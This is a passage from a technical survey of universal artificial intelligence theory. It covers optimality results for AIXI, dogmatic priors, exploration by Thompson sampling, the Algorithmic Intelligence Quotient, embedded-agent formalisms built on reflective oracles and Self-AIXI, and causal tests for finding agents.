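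Asymptotic optimality avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best it could do from where it now is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that, even by this standard, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, for any computable discount. For example, suppose that in one environment "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run would lose it a substantial part of its value. In a second environment, a long enough unbroken run of "down" after that point unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never makes such a run, so it gets the same rewards in both environments. In the second, it keeps getting 1/2 when it could have had at least 3/4.

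Weak asymptotic optimality permits occasional long explorations, provided they become rare. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a policy that achieves this optimality in all deterministic computable environments, though no computable policy can. For the discount $1/(k(k+1))$, they proved that no policy can, computable or not. This discount makes the agent look further ahead over time, a property Hutter had found appealing.

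Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would at least meet the weak standard. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it doesn't, because it eventually stops exploring.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter's paper shows how badly this can go. Take any computable policy, however foolish, and call it the dogma. Then define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent obeys the dogma, but gives reward 0 forever after the first act of disobedience. Call this environment $\nu$, and form a new mixture

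$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. Every environment still has some positive weight, so this is a legitimate universal mixture, and some reference machine produces it.

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so their weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, whatever the agent sees. On a scale where full reward in every round is worth 1, disobeying is worth 0 if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.0099, so AIXI obeys whenever it expects obeying to be worth more than 0.01.

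Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. Following it earns an average of 1/3 per round, far more than 0.01, so AIXI never tries anything else, even though guessing by coin toss would average 1/2.

Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its Legg-Hutter score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also conclude that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Anyone who knows AIXI's first action can rig the test against it by giving nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to the minimum reward forever and any other action leads to the maximum.

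AIXI explores only when it expects the information to raise its reward. That expectation comes from the prior, and a dogmatic prior makes exploration look disastrous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since no remaining optimality result is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. They allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard.

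### Choosing a better machine

One could reply that the machines in these proofs are contrived. On one of them, designed for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ rounds, every program starts with $m$ random bits that scramble the agent's actions. All policies then have the same value, so all are optimal. This machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, and few people would call it natural.

Defining a natural machine is harder. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how machines simulate one another. He took the probability that one machine simulates another to depend on the length of the interpreter, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

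Short interpreters don't rule out dogmatism either. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the complexity of the ordinary machine and of the dogma, so a simple dogma adds few.

### Making the agent explore

The other reply is to keep the prior and change how the agent acts. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from his 2013 thesis, adds phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent. It is weakly asymptotically optimal for suitable discounts, regardless of the reference machine. Earlier, in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Sunehag and Hutter obtained a guarantee for finite or compact classes of environments with an optimistic agent, which acts on favourable hypotheses until experience refutes them.

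Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, achieves something similar with a simple procedure. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment until most of the discounted future has passed, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment, and so does the probability of a gap larger than any given size. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and doesn't guarantee that the gap will vanish in every run.

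*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the intuition. Some of the environments the agent might draw lead it to a policy that works nearly as well as the best one, so these do no harm. Others predict more reward than the true environment offers, so when the agent acts on them, it earns less than predicted, which is evidence against them. The rest predict less reward than the true environment offers, and they become less credible when the agent acts on a good draw and earns more than they predicted.

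A dogmatic prior can't keep such an agent obedient forever. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary part of the mixture, and eventually one of these draws leads the agent to disobey. If it then receives anything other than the threatened percept, the weight of $\nu$ falls to zero.

The drawback is that the agent also tries actions that turn out to be fatal. In the heaven-and-hell example, if the agent assigns probability 0.8 to environment L and 0.2 to R, Thompson sampling presses left with probability 0.8. If it does so and R is the true environment, it never gets another reward. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from hell. Lattimore and Hutter consider this problem unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps. For the same reason, Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good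 criterion. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to lose reward or be dangerous.

A stricter measure is regret, here the expected reward an agent loses over time compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's average regret per round goes to zero, provided that the environment is recoverable, meaning roughly that the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and that the discount meets some further conditions.

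Agents that explore at random can also meet the strong standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. If Inq's horizon is bounded, its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, including those that behave randomly.

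### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

The score is incomputable, but sampling can estimate something like it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs, ran each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent collected. The average needs no explicit weights, because each extra bit of length already halves a program's chance of being drawn.

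Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes an observation and a reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in any round, since some would never halt. They also replaced the original definition's capped total reward with undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of rounds. The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards have their sign reversed. They ran every program both ways, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

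They tested six kinds of agent, mostly on 10,000 programs each. With 100,000 rounds per program, the order from worst to best was:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which usually takes the action with the best average reward and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), an extension of Q(0).
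5. HLQ(λ), a version that adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, the approximation to AIXI by Veness and colleagues.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter trials every learning agent did worse, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its complex model takes a long time to learn. Giving it more simulations for planning consistently raised its score. Letting it use a longer history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of 8, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

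The results didn't change much when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols or swapped the positions of reward and observation. But these were all small changes to one machine, so they give little evidence of how an unrelated machine would rank the agents. Bill Hibbard had warned in 2009 that some machines give absurd results, and Legg and Veness call this perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. They took some hope from the results matching expectations on BF, the first machine they tried, but such agreement is weak evidence when there is no independent way to check the expectations.

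Almost 40% of the programs sampled as environments had 10 symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than 5 symbols uninteresting and many with about 30 incomprehensible. To get more precise estimates, they sampled programs of 20 to 40 symbols more heavily and corrected for this in the average.

Two related tests have different limitations. In the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, the test-taker gives the next letter in sequences of known complexity, such as a, d, g, j. People can take it, but it doesn't test exploration, and finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running over 2 trillion programs. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues instead used small environments with 3, 6 or 9 states and found that people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of these environments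 suited algorithms better than people.

### Is this a definition of intelligence?

The score does not depend on how an agent produces its actions. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in an enormous table. Leike and Hutter give a similar example, in which later rewards are discounted and a table of AIXI's first $k$ actions scores arbitrarily close to AIXI if $k$ is large enough. Legg and Hutter would call a table intelligent if it really did succeed across a huge range of environments, regardless of how it worked. They also leave efficiency out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would be no more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

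The appeal to Occam's razor is more controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. The argument does seem to have a gap, because preferring simple hypotheses may be a good way to learn without success in a simple world counting for more than success in a complicated one. People, for instance, have brains specialised for a complicated world, and Legg and Hutter concede that humans might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

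Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares reward maximisation with five other definitions of intelligence, using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for replacing vague concepts with exact ones. Chen favours defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Including benefit brings back much of the difficulty, since measuring it requires deciding what counts as a benefit and in which circumstances.

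In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still use the score, though explicitly not literally, to help ground their informal definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI would have roughly the ability of a median person, and superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Neither definition has a numerical threshold. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method together. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

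They acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong target for building systems useful in this one. One remedy is to count only tasks of human interest, but this would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A milder remedy is to choose a reference machine on which the tasks people care about have short programs. Legg and Veness had already suggested in 2011 that building three-dimensional space and elementary physics into the machine would make the score more relevant to the real world, but much harder to implement.

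## Placing the ideal agent inside its world

AIXI deals with the world only through an interface. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons without suspecting that the game is simulating them. A real AI system would be a computer in the same world it acts on, and that world could damage or reprogram it. Researchers call an agent modelled as part of its world an embedded agent.

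### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments, but AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. So none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains its own computation or a second AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the theorem guaranteeing accurate forecasts therefore doesn't apply when two AIXIs interact.

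AIXI also can't represent a change to its own program. Suppose a task lasts 20 rounds, and in each round pressing right gives a reward of 1 and pressing left gives nothing. In the first round only, there is also a red button, which gives a reward of 5 but rewrites the agent's program so that it presses left from then on. AIXI's planning formula assumes that it will choose the best action in every future round, even after its program has been rewritten. So even if AIXI knows the reward for every button, it expects a total of $5 + 19 = 24$ from pressing red first and 20 from always pressing right, and it presses red and receives only 5.

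AIXI's nearest hypotheses are environments in which the buttons stop giving reward after red is pressed, or in which the percepts end. These could lead AIXI to avoid the red button, but they describe a change in the world that leaves the agent's way of choosing intact.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

The smallest fix is to let a single distribution predict the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures over sequences of alternating actions and percepts, so each one describes an agent and its environment together. Joint AIXI uses their mixture, $\xi_U$, to predict what would follow each action, and then plans as AIXI does.

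Its own actions now count as evidence. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, a hypothesis $\nu$ that started with weight $w_\nu$ has the weight

$$w_\nu(ha) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

In AIXI, only the percepts affect the weights. Here $\nu(ha)$ includes the probability that $\nu$ assigned to the agent's actions, so a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted them.

This can change what the agent prefers. Take two hypotheses with equal weight. In the first, the agent presses left 90% of the time and always gets a reward of 1. In the second, it presses left 10% of the time and never gets a reward. The choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis, so an agent that updated only on percepts would expect a reward of 0.5 from either button. For joint AIXI, pressing left raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9 and pressing right lowers it to 0.1, so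 it expects a reward of 0.9 from pressing left and 0.1 from pressing right. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, in which the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward given that it takes that action, whereas causal decision theory counts only what an action causes.

Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter proved one negative result and one positive one, both by adapting theorems from 2011 on predicting selected bits of a sequence. The negative result concerns perhaps the simplest environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never learns this rule, and in infinitely many rounds the probability it gives to the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. AIXI's own mixture does learn the rule, because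 it gives this environment a fixed positive weight and the environment always predicts the reward correctly.

The positive result requires a small change to the mixture called normalisation, which divides a semimeasure's probabilities for the next symbol by their sum so that they add up to one. For example, 1/2 and 1/4 become 2/3 and 1/3. The normalised mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that behave randomly, but the question is open.

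Both theorems allow an adversary to choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter made this assumption because the agent's planner lies outside its hypothesis class, so they had no useful guarantee about what it would do. But the sequence that defeats the mixture is incomputable and contrived, and joint AIXI may never produce it. The positive result also doesn't show that joint AIXI acts well, because its guarantee, like AIXI's, covers only forecasts for the actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

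They also mention a hybrid that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as both AIXI's mixture and the joint mixture. It can therefore still learn the copying environment, but they don't develop it into an agent.

### Agents that can predict their equals

Joint AIXI's problem is that it is more complex than anything it can predict. Solving this requires a class of hypotheses that contains the best agents for that same class. Game theorists know a version of this as the grain of truth problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict one another if each initially assigns a positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do.

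Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the repeated game, one such class contains every strategy that cooperates until some round $t$ or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, some best reply is in the same class. That reply may be to start defecting one round before the opponent is likely to.

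Enlarging the class of strategies each player considers leads to a loop. If player 1's best reply isn't among the strategies player 2 considers, adding it changes player 2's beliefs and hence player 2's best reply, which may now be missing from the strategies player 1 considers. Adding that one changes player 1's best reply again. Including every possible strategy doesn't help either, because there are uncountably many and no useful prior covers them all.

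Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this loop. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A halting oracle can determine only whether ordinary programs halt, not programs that consult the oracle themselves, so an agent that used one still couldn't predict itself. The question put to a reflective oracle is whether a given program, on a given input, will output a given symbol with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$. If a program might never output anything, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible symbols.

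The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether it will itself print A with probability greater than 1/2, then print B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability $q$, the program prints A with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is above 1/2, A has a probability below 1/2, so the oracle should always say no. If $q$ is below 1/2, A has a probability above 1/2, so the oracle should always say yes. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, because A then has a probability of exactly 1/2 and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

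Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device in 2016 to construct the first large class with a grain of truth. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, extend that work and say that it hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their class contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can follow, including all computable strategies.

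The key step is to show that best replies stay inside the class. An agent can use the oracle to estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but that doesn't settle ties, which also made AIXI harder to compute. The agent instead builds a program that outputs $\alpha$ with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\bigr]$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.7 and $\beta$ 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the two are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either action is best.

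The class also contains a strategy, $\zeta$, that represents uncertainty about all the others. For each strategy in the class, $\zeta$ gives any sequence of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if each player in a computable repeated game plays optimally while expecting the others to play $\zeta$, their play almost surely comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

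Matching pennies shows why this is surprising. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player can be exploited, so equilibrium play has to be random. Yet a Bayesian player always has a best reply that isn't random, and the theorem's assumptions don't require the players to randomise.

If the players don't know the game either, Bayesian planning isn't enough, because a player with a dogmatic prior may never explore. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead. They prove that there are limit-computable strategies such that, in any computable game, the probability that each player is within a small margin of its best reply approaches 1.

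All of this assumes that the players share one reflective oracle and have unlimited computation. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can still approximate the whole construction. Wyeth and Hutter consider an AIXI built on such an oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency, but they call its lack of computational limits a serious drawback. They also say it is unclear how such an agent would treat the prospect of improving its own program.

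Meulemans and colleagues classify these oracle-based agents as decoupled, meaning that each still treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts. The red button example supports this classification. An AIXI with a reflective oracle can predict another agent as powerful as itself, but it plans as if it will choose every future action, so it still values the red button at 24.

### Self-AIXI

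Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own behaviour. It keeps one mixture over environments, $\xi$, and another over policies it might be following, $\zeta$. It chooses the immediate action with the highest expected reward, assuming it then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts, rather than planning all the way to the horizon.

In Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, resting at the bottom earns a reward of 1, climbing earns 0, and sliding down after climbing earns 16. Suppose two rounds remain and Self-AIXI predicts that, once at the top, it would slide down with probability 0.5. Climbing is then worth 8 and resting at most 2, so it climbs. At the top it slides, because sliding is the better action there, and $\zeta$ shifts towards policies that slide. As the agent sees itself make such improvements, it expects more of them, so even though it plans only one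 step ahead, it can come to act like an agent that plans much further.

A poor self-model can also keep the agent at the bottom. If the agent predicts only a 5% chance that it would slide, it values climbing at 0.8, so it rests and never sees what it would have done at the top. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI only under further assumptions about the two mixtures. One is that $\zeta$ learns to predict Self-AIXI's real policy, which requires $\zeta$ to include that policy. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the 2023 paper left open whether any suitable class exists. In 2025, their group and Wyeth and colleagues independently showed that reflective oracles provide one.

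The self-model lets the agent represent its own modification. If $\zeta$ predicts that the agent will press left forever after pressing red, Self-AIXI values the red button at 5. It will then choose right if it otherwise expects to press right more than about a fifth of the time. But the convergence theorem doesn't cover a case in which the button actually has this effect, because it assumes that the agent keeps choosing by its own rule.

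Self-AIXI uses its actions to update only its mixture over its own possible policies, and its percepts to update only its mixture over environments. If it meets an exact copy of itself, it therefore learns nothing about the copy from its own choices.

### From environments to universes

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two mixtures. They define a universe, $\lambda$, as a probability distribution over whole histories of one agent's actions and percepts. It has an agent part, $\lambda(a \mid h)$, for the probability of the next action, and an environment part, $\lambda(e \mid ha)$, for the probability of the next percept. The environment part may include other agents. An embedded Bayesian agent keeps a weighted mixture of universes, $\rho$, and updates it on both actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does. The mixture contains both a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model,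 $\rho(e \mid ha)$.

An embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward under the environment model. $\rho$ must give every history positive probability so that the model has a forecast for every action. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a grain of uncertainty.

Their first theorem is that if $\rho$ gives every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, its forecasts almost surely converge to the true probabilities of both the agent's actions and its percepts. This condition is harder to meet than for an ordinary environment. The true universe includes the agent, whose policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe it has to fit.

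What separates these agents from decoupled ones is the link between their beliefs about themselves and their beliefs about everything else. For a universe made up of policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$, Meulemans and colleagues measure the link by

$$S(\lambda, w) = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where $w$ is the prior. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to a universe where it and its opponent both cooperate, and 1/2 to one where both defect. Each policy and each environment then has a probability of 1/2 on its own, so $S = \log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit for both universes. If $S$ is zero for every universe, an embedded best response is the same as an ordinary one. If it is positive, the agent's choices tell it something about its surroundings.

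The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice as the agent:

$$\text{cooperate: } 2q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q$$

Cooperating is better if $q > 3/4$, and against a perfect copy it earns 2 instead of 1. A decoupled agent assumes the opponent cooperates with the same probability $c$ whatever the agent does. It expects $2c$ from cooperating and $1 + 2c$ from defecting, so it always defects.

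Whether cooperation is rational here depends on whether one accepts evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities. A causal decision theorist would reply that the agent's choice does not affect the copy's. Pedro Ortega has proposed treating an agent's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about what the copy will choose.

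The argument for linked beliefs is stronger for prediction. The best general bound on an agent's total prediction loss in universe $\lambda$ is $-\log w(\lambda)$ with linked beliefs and $-\log w(\pi)w(\nu)$ with separate ones, and the difference is $S$. These bounds can be loose, and linked beliefs can do worse in a particular universe. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the universe is drawn from the prior, linked beliefs do at least as well on average. A simplicity prior also creates these links by itself. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, while two copies of one program take little more than 1,000, so the prior gives much more weight to worlds where agents resemble one another.

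A group of these agents doesn't necessarily settle into a Nash equilibrium, which assumes that the others' choices stay fixed when one player changes. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. The table shows which equilibria agents with a grain of truth approach in the long run. "Correlated" means the agents have different but related private observations of what has happened.

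| Setting | Decoupled agents | Embedded agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game, all actions visible | Nash equilibrium | Subjective embedded equilibrium |
| General environment, partly hidden | Subjective correlated equilibrium | Subjective correlated embedded equilibrium |

A subjective equilibrium can be bad. Agents may hold false beliefs about the results of actions they never take, and observation won't correct those beliefs. A dogmatic prior could therefore trap an embedded agent as it traps AIXI.

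The remaining task is to find a large class of universes with a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to this setting. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that one exists. It can predict universes whose agents use the same inductor to make their own predictions.

The framework still describes everything as one agent's sequence of actions and percepts. An embedded best response also ignores the self-model when it plans, so it too would press the red button. Meulemans and colleagues define a version that, like Self-AIXI, looks one step ahead and uses the self-model for later steps. This version could represent being reprogrammed. But their convergence theorem again assumes that the true universe contains an agent that keeps following its planning rule.

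### An agent made of the world's own parts

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012 with what they called space-time embedded intelligence. They described several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, the environment is a running machine and the agent is a collection of bits on its tape. The environment can then alter or erase the agent like anything else on the tape. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of embedded agency, but they aren't convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

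None of these proposals explains how an agent should learn when its memory and computing power are limited. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from that limit. Its environments can simulate any computer, and each small part changes according to the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a pattern in a finite region of such a world, with inputs, outputs and an internal state. If the inputs include everything outside that can affect the internal state over some number of steps, the pattern is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary agent interacting with a partly hidden environment, and the interface between the two is a feature of the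 world's dynamics.

Such an agent can never match its world, because its capacity is finite and the world's is not. Lewandowski and colleagues give it a goal other than reward, which they call interactivity:

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

An agent that does the same thing forever scores close to zero, because its future is simple even without knowing its past. One that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent that keeps repeating a random block of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000, but it has to store the block. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable interactivity depends on the agent's capacity. They also prove, for a version of interactivity based on prediction errors, that an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal.

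Lewandowski and colleagues tested this version with neural networks that observed only their own actions. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear step between layers soon failed to produce any predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which lack that step, sustained their interactivity and achieved more of it with more layers. The researchers speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity can also learn reward-seeking behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, but they haven't proved it.

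## Finding agents by causal experiment

The theories of AIXI and its successors all start with an agent, even when they place it inside the world it acts on. Causal experiments are useful when a researcher has a system but doesn't yet know which of its parts, if any, are agents. Kenton and colleagues propose to find out by changing the effects of the parts' actions. By their definition, a part is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

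One example is a firm that sets a price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew it, the firm would probably charge a different price. A rock that happens to block a pipe, however, would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. In ordinary conditions the price may be ideal for making a profit and the rock ideal for blocking the pipe, so the difference shows up only when someone changes the conditions.

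Orseau, McGill and Legg had proposed a different test, under which a system is an agent if its behaviour has a short description in terms of a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that if a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its policy is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. They also object that a description of what a system actually does doesn't distinguish an accidental fit, like the rock's, from an intended one. Their own test avoids both problems, since even a very simple policy can adapt and the rock can't. However, their test requires experiments on the system, whereas Orseau and colleagues need only a record of its inputs and outputs.

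### Rules as variables

An ordinary causal model treats the rules that connect its variables as fixed. To ask how a choice would change if its consequences changed, a researcher has to let the rules themselves vary and influence one another. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair every ordinary variable, which they call an object-level variable, with a mechanism variable that specifies how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The resulting diagram is called a mechanised causal graph.

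In the first section's example of the mouse on the icy floor, the object-level variables are the direction the mouse chooses ($D$), its final position ($X$), and whether it finds the cheese ($U$). Each has a mechanism variable, written as the same letter with a tilde. $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde X$ is the probability $p$ that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and $\tilde U$ is the probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right.

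Such a graph has three kinds of edges (arrows). Some connect object-level variables, as in $D \to X \to U$. Others run from each mechanism variable to its own object-level variable. The rest connect mechanism variables with each other, and these are used to identify agents. Edges between mechanism variables may form loops, unlike those between object-level variables, because two players may each adapt their rule to the other's.

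An experimenter can intervene on a mechanism or on an object-level variable, but the mouse can adapt only to the first kind of intervention. Suppose the mouse faces the same task many times and learns only from earlier rounds. Making the floor icier in every round is an intervention on a mechanism, and the mouse can learn to allow for it. Picking the mouse up in one late round and putting it down on the right is an intervention on an object-level variable. It changes where the mouse is without changing how slippery the floor is, and it comes after the mouse has settled on a rule. Researchers also call mechanism interventions "pre-policy" and object-level interventions "post-policy". To observe the mouse's rule, the experimenter watches many rounds after the learning has settled, though strictly speaking this would take infinitely many rounds.

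Kenton and colleagues show how to derive a mechanised graph from repeated play, using a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options such as slot machines and receives a reward. Over two rounds, the program's rule in round 2 depends on which machine it chose in round 1 and what it won, and its winnings depend on the payout rule. If the researcher leaves the first round's choice and winnings out of the graph, this indirect route becomes a direct edge from the payout rule in round 1 to the program's rule in round 2. The researcher then merges the payout rules of both rounds into one variable and the program's rules into another. The resulting graph has an edge from the mechanism of the reward (the payout rule) to the mechanism of the choice (the program's rule). This edge appears to run backwards in time, since the choice comes before the reward in every round, but it summarises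 what the program learnt over many rounds.

### Changing the ice and the cheese

The first step of the procedure is to find all the edges. Take any two variables, $W$ and $V$, and let $Y$ stand for all the others. The experimenter fixes $Y$ at some setting $y$ and tries different values of $W$. There is an edge from $W$ to $V$ if, for some $y$ and some pair of values $w$ and $w'$,

$$P(V \mid \text{do}(Y=y,\, W=w)) \neq P(V \mid \text{do}(Y=y,\, W=w'))$$

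Fixing everything else ensures the effect is direct. If a keeper moved the cheese whenever the ice changed, the mouse might change direction because of the cheese alone. With the cheese's distribution fixed, the mouse must be responding to the ice if it still changes direction.

If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Either it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or it slips left and the cheese is there. Trying to go left succeeds in all the other cases. The table gives the results for four settings of the floor and the cheese.

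| Chance of moving as intended ($p$) | Chance that the cheese is on the right ($q$) | Going right pays | Going left pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

Only the cheese's distribution changes between the first row and the second. The mouse switches from right to left, which reveals the edge $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. Only the ice changes between the second row and the third, and it now reverses most moves. The mouse goes right so that it slips left, where the cheese usually is, which reveals the edge $\tilde X \to \tilde D$. There are no edges in the other direction, because training the mouse to follow a different rule wouldn't change the ice or the cheese's distribution.

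### What the mouse wants and what is only useful

The mouse responds to both changes, but it wants only the cheese. The ice matters to the mouse because the mouse's position determines whether it gets the cheese. To separate what an agent values for its own sake from what is merely useful to it, Kenton and colleagues cut a variable off from its effects and repeat the experiment. They make the cut at the level of mechanisms so that the agent can learn about it.

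Suppose a coin toss now decides whether the mouse gets any cheese, wherever it ends up. Both directions then have an expected utility of 0.5 for every value of $p$, so the mouse no longer has a reason to change direction when the ice changes, and the response to $\tilde X$ stops. The response to $\tilde U$ can't be stopped this way, because nothing in the graph depends on $U$, so there is no link from $U$ to cut.

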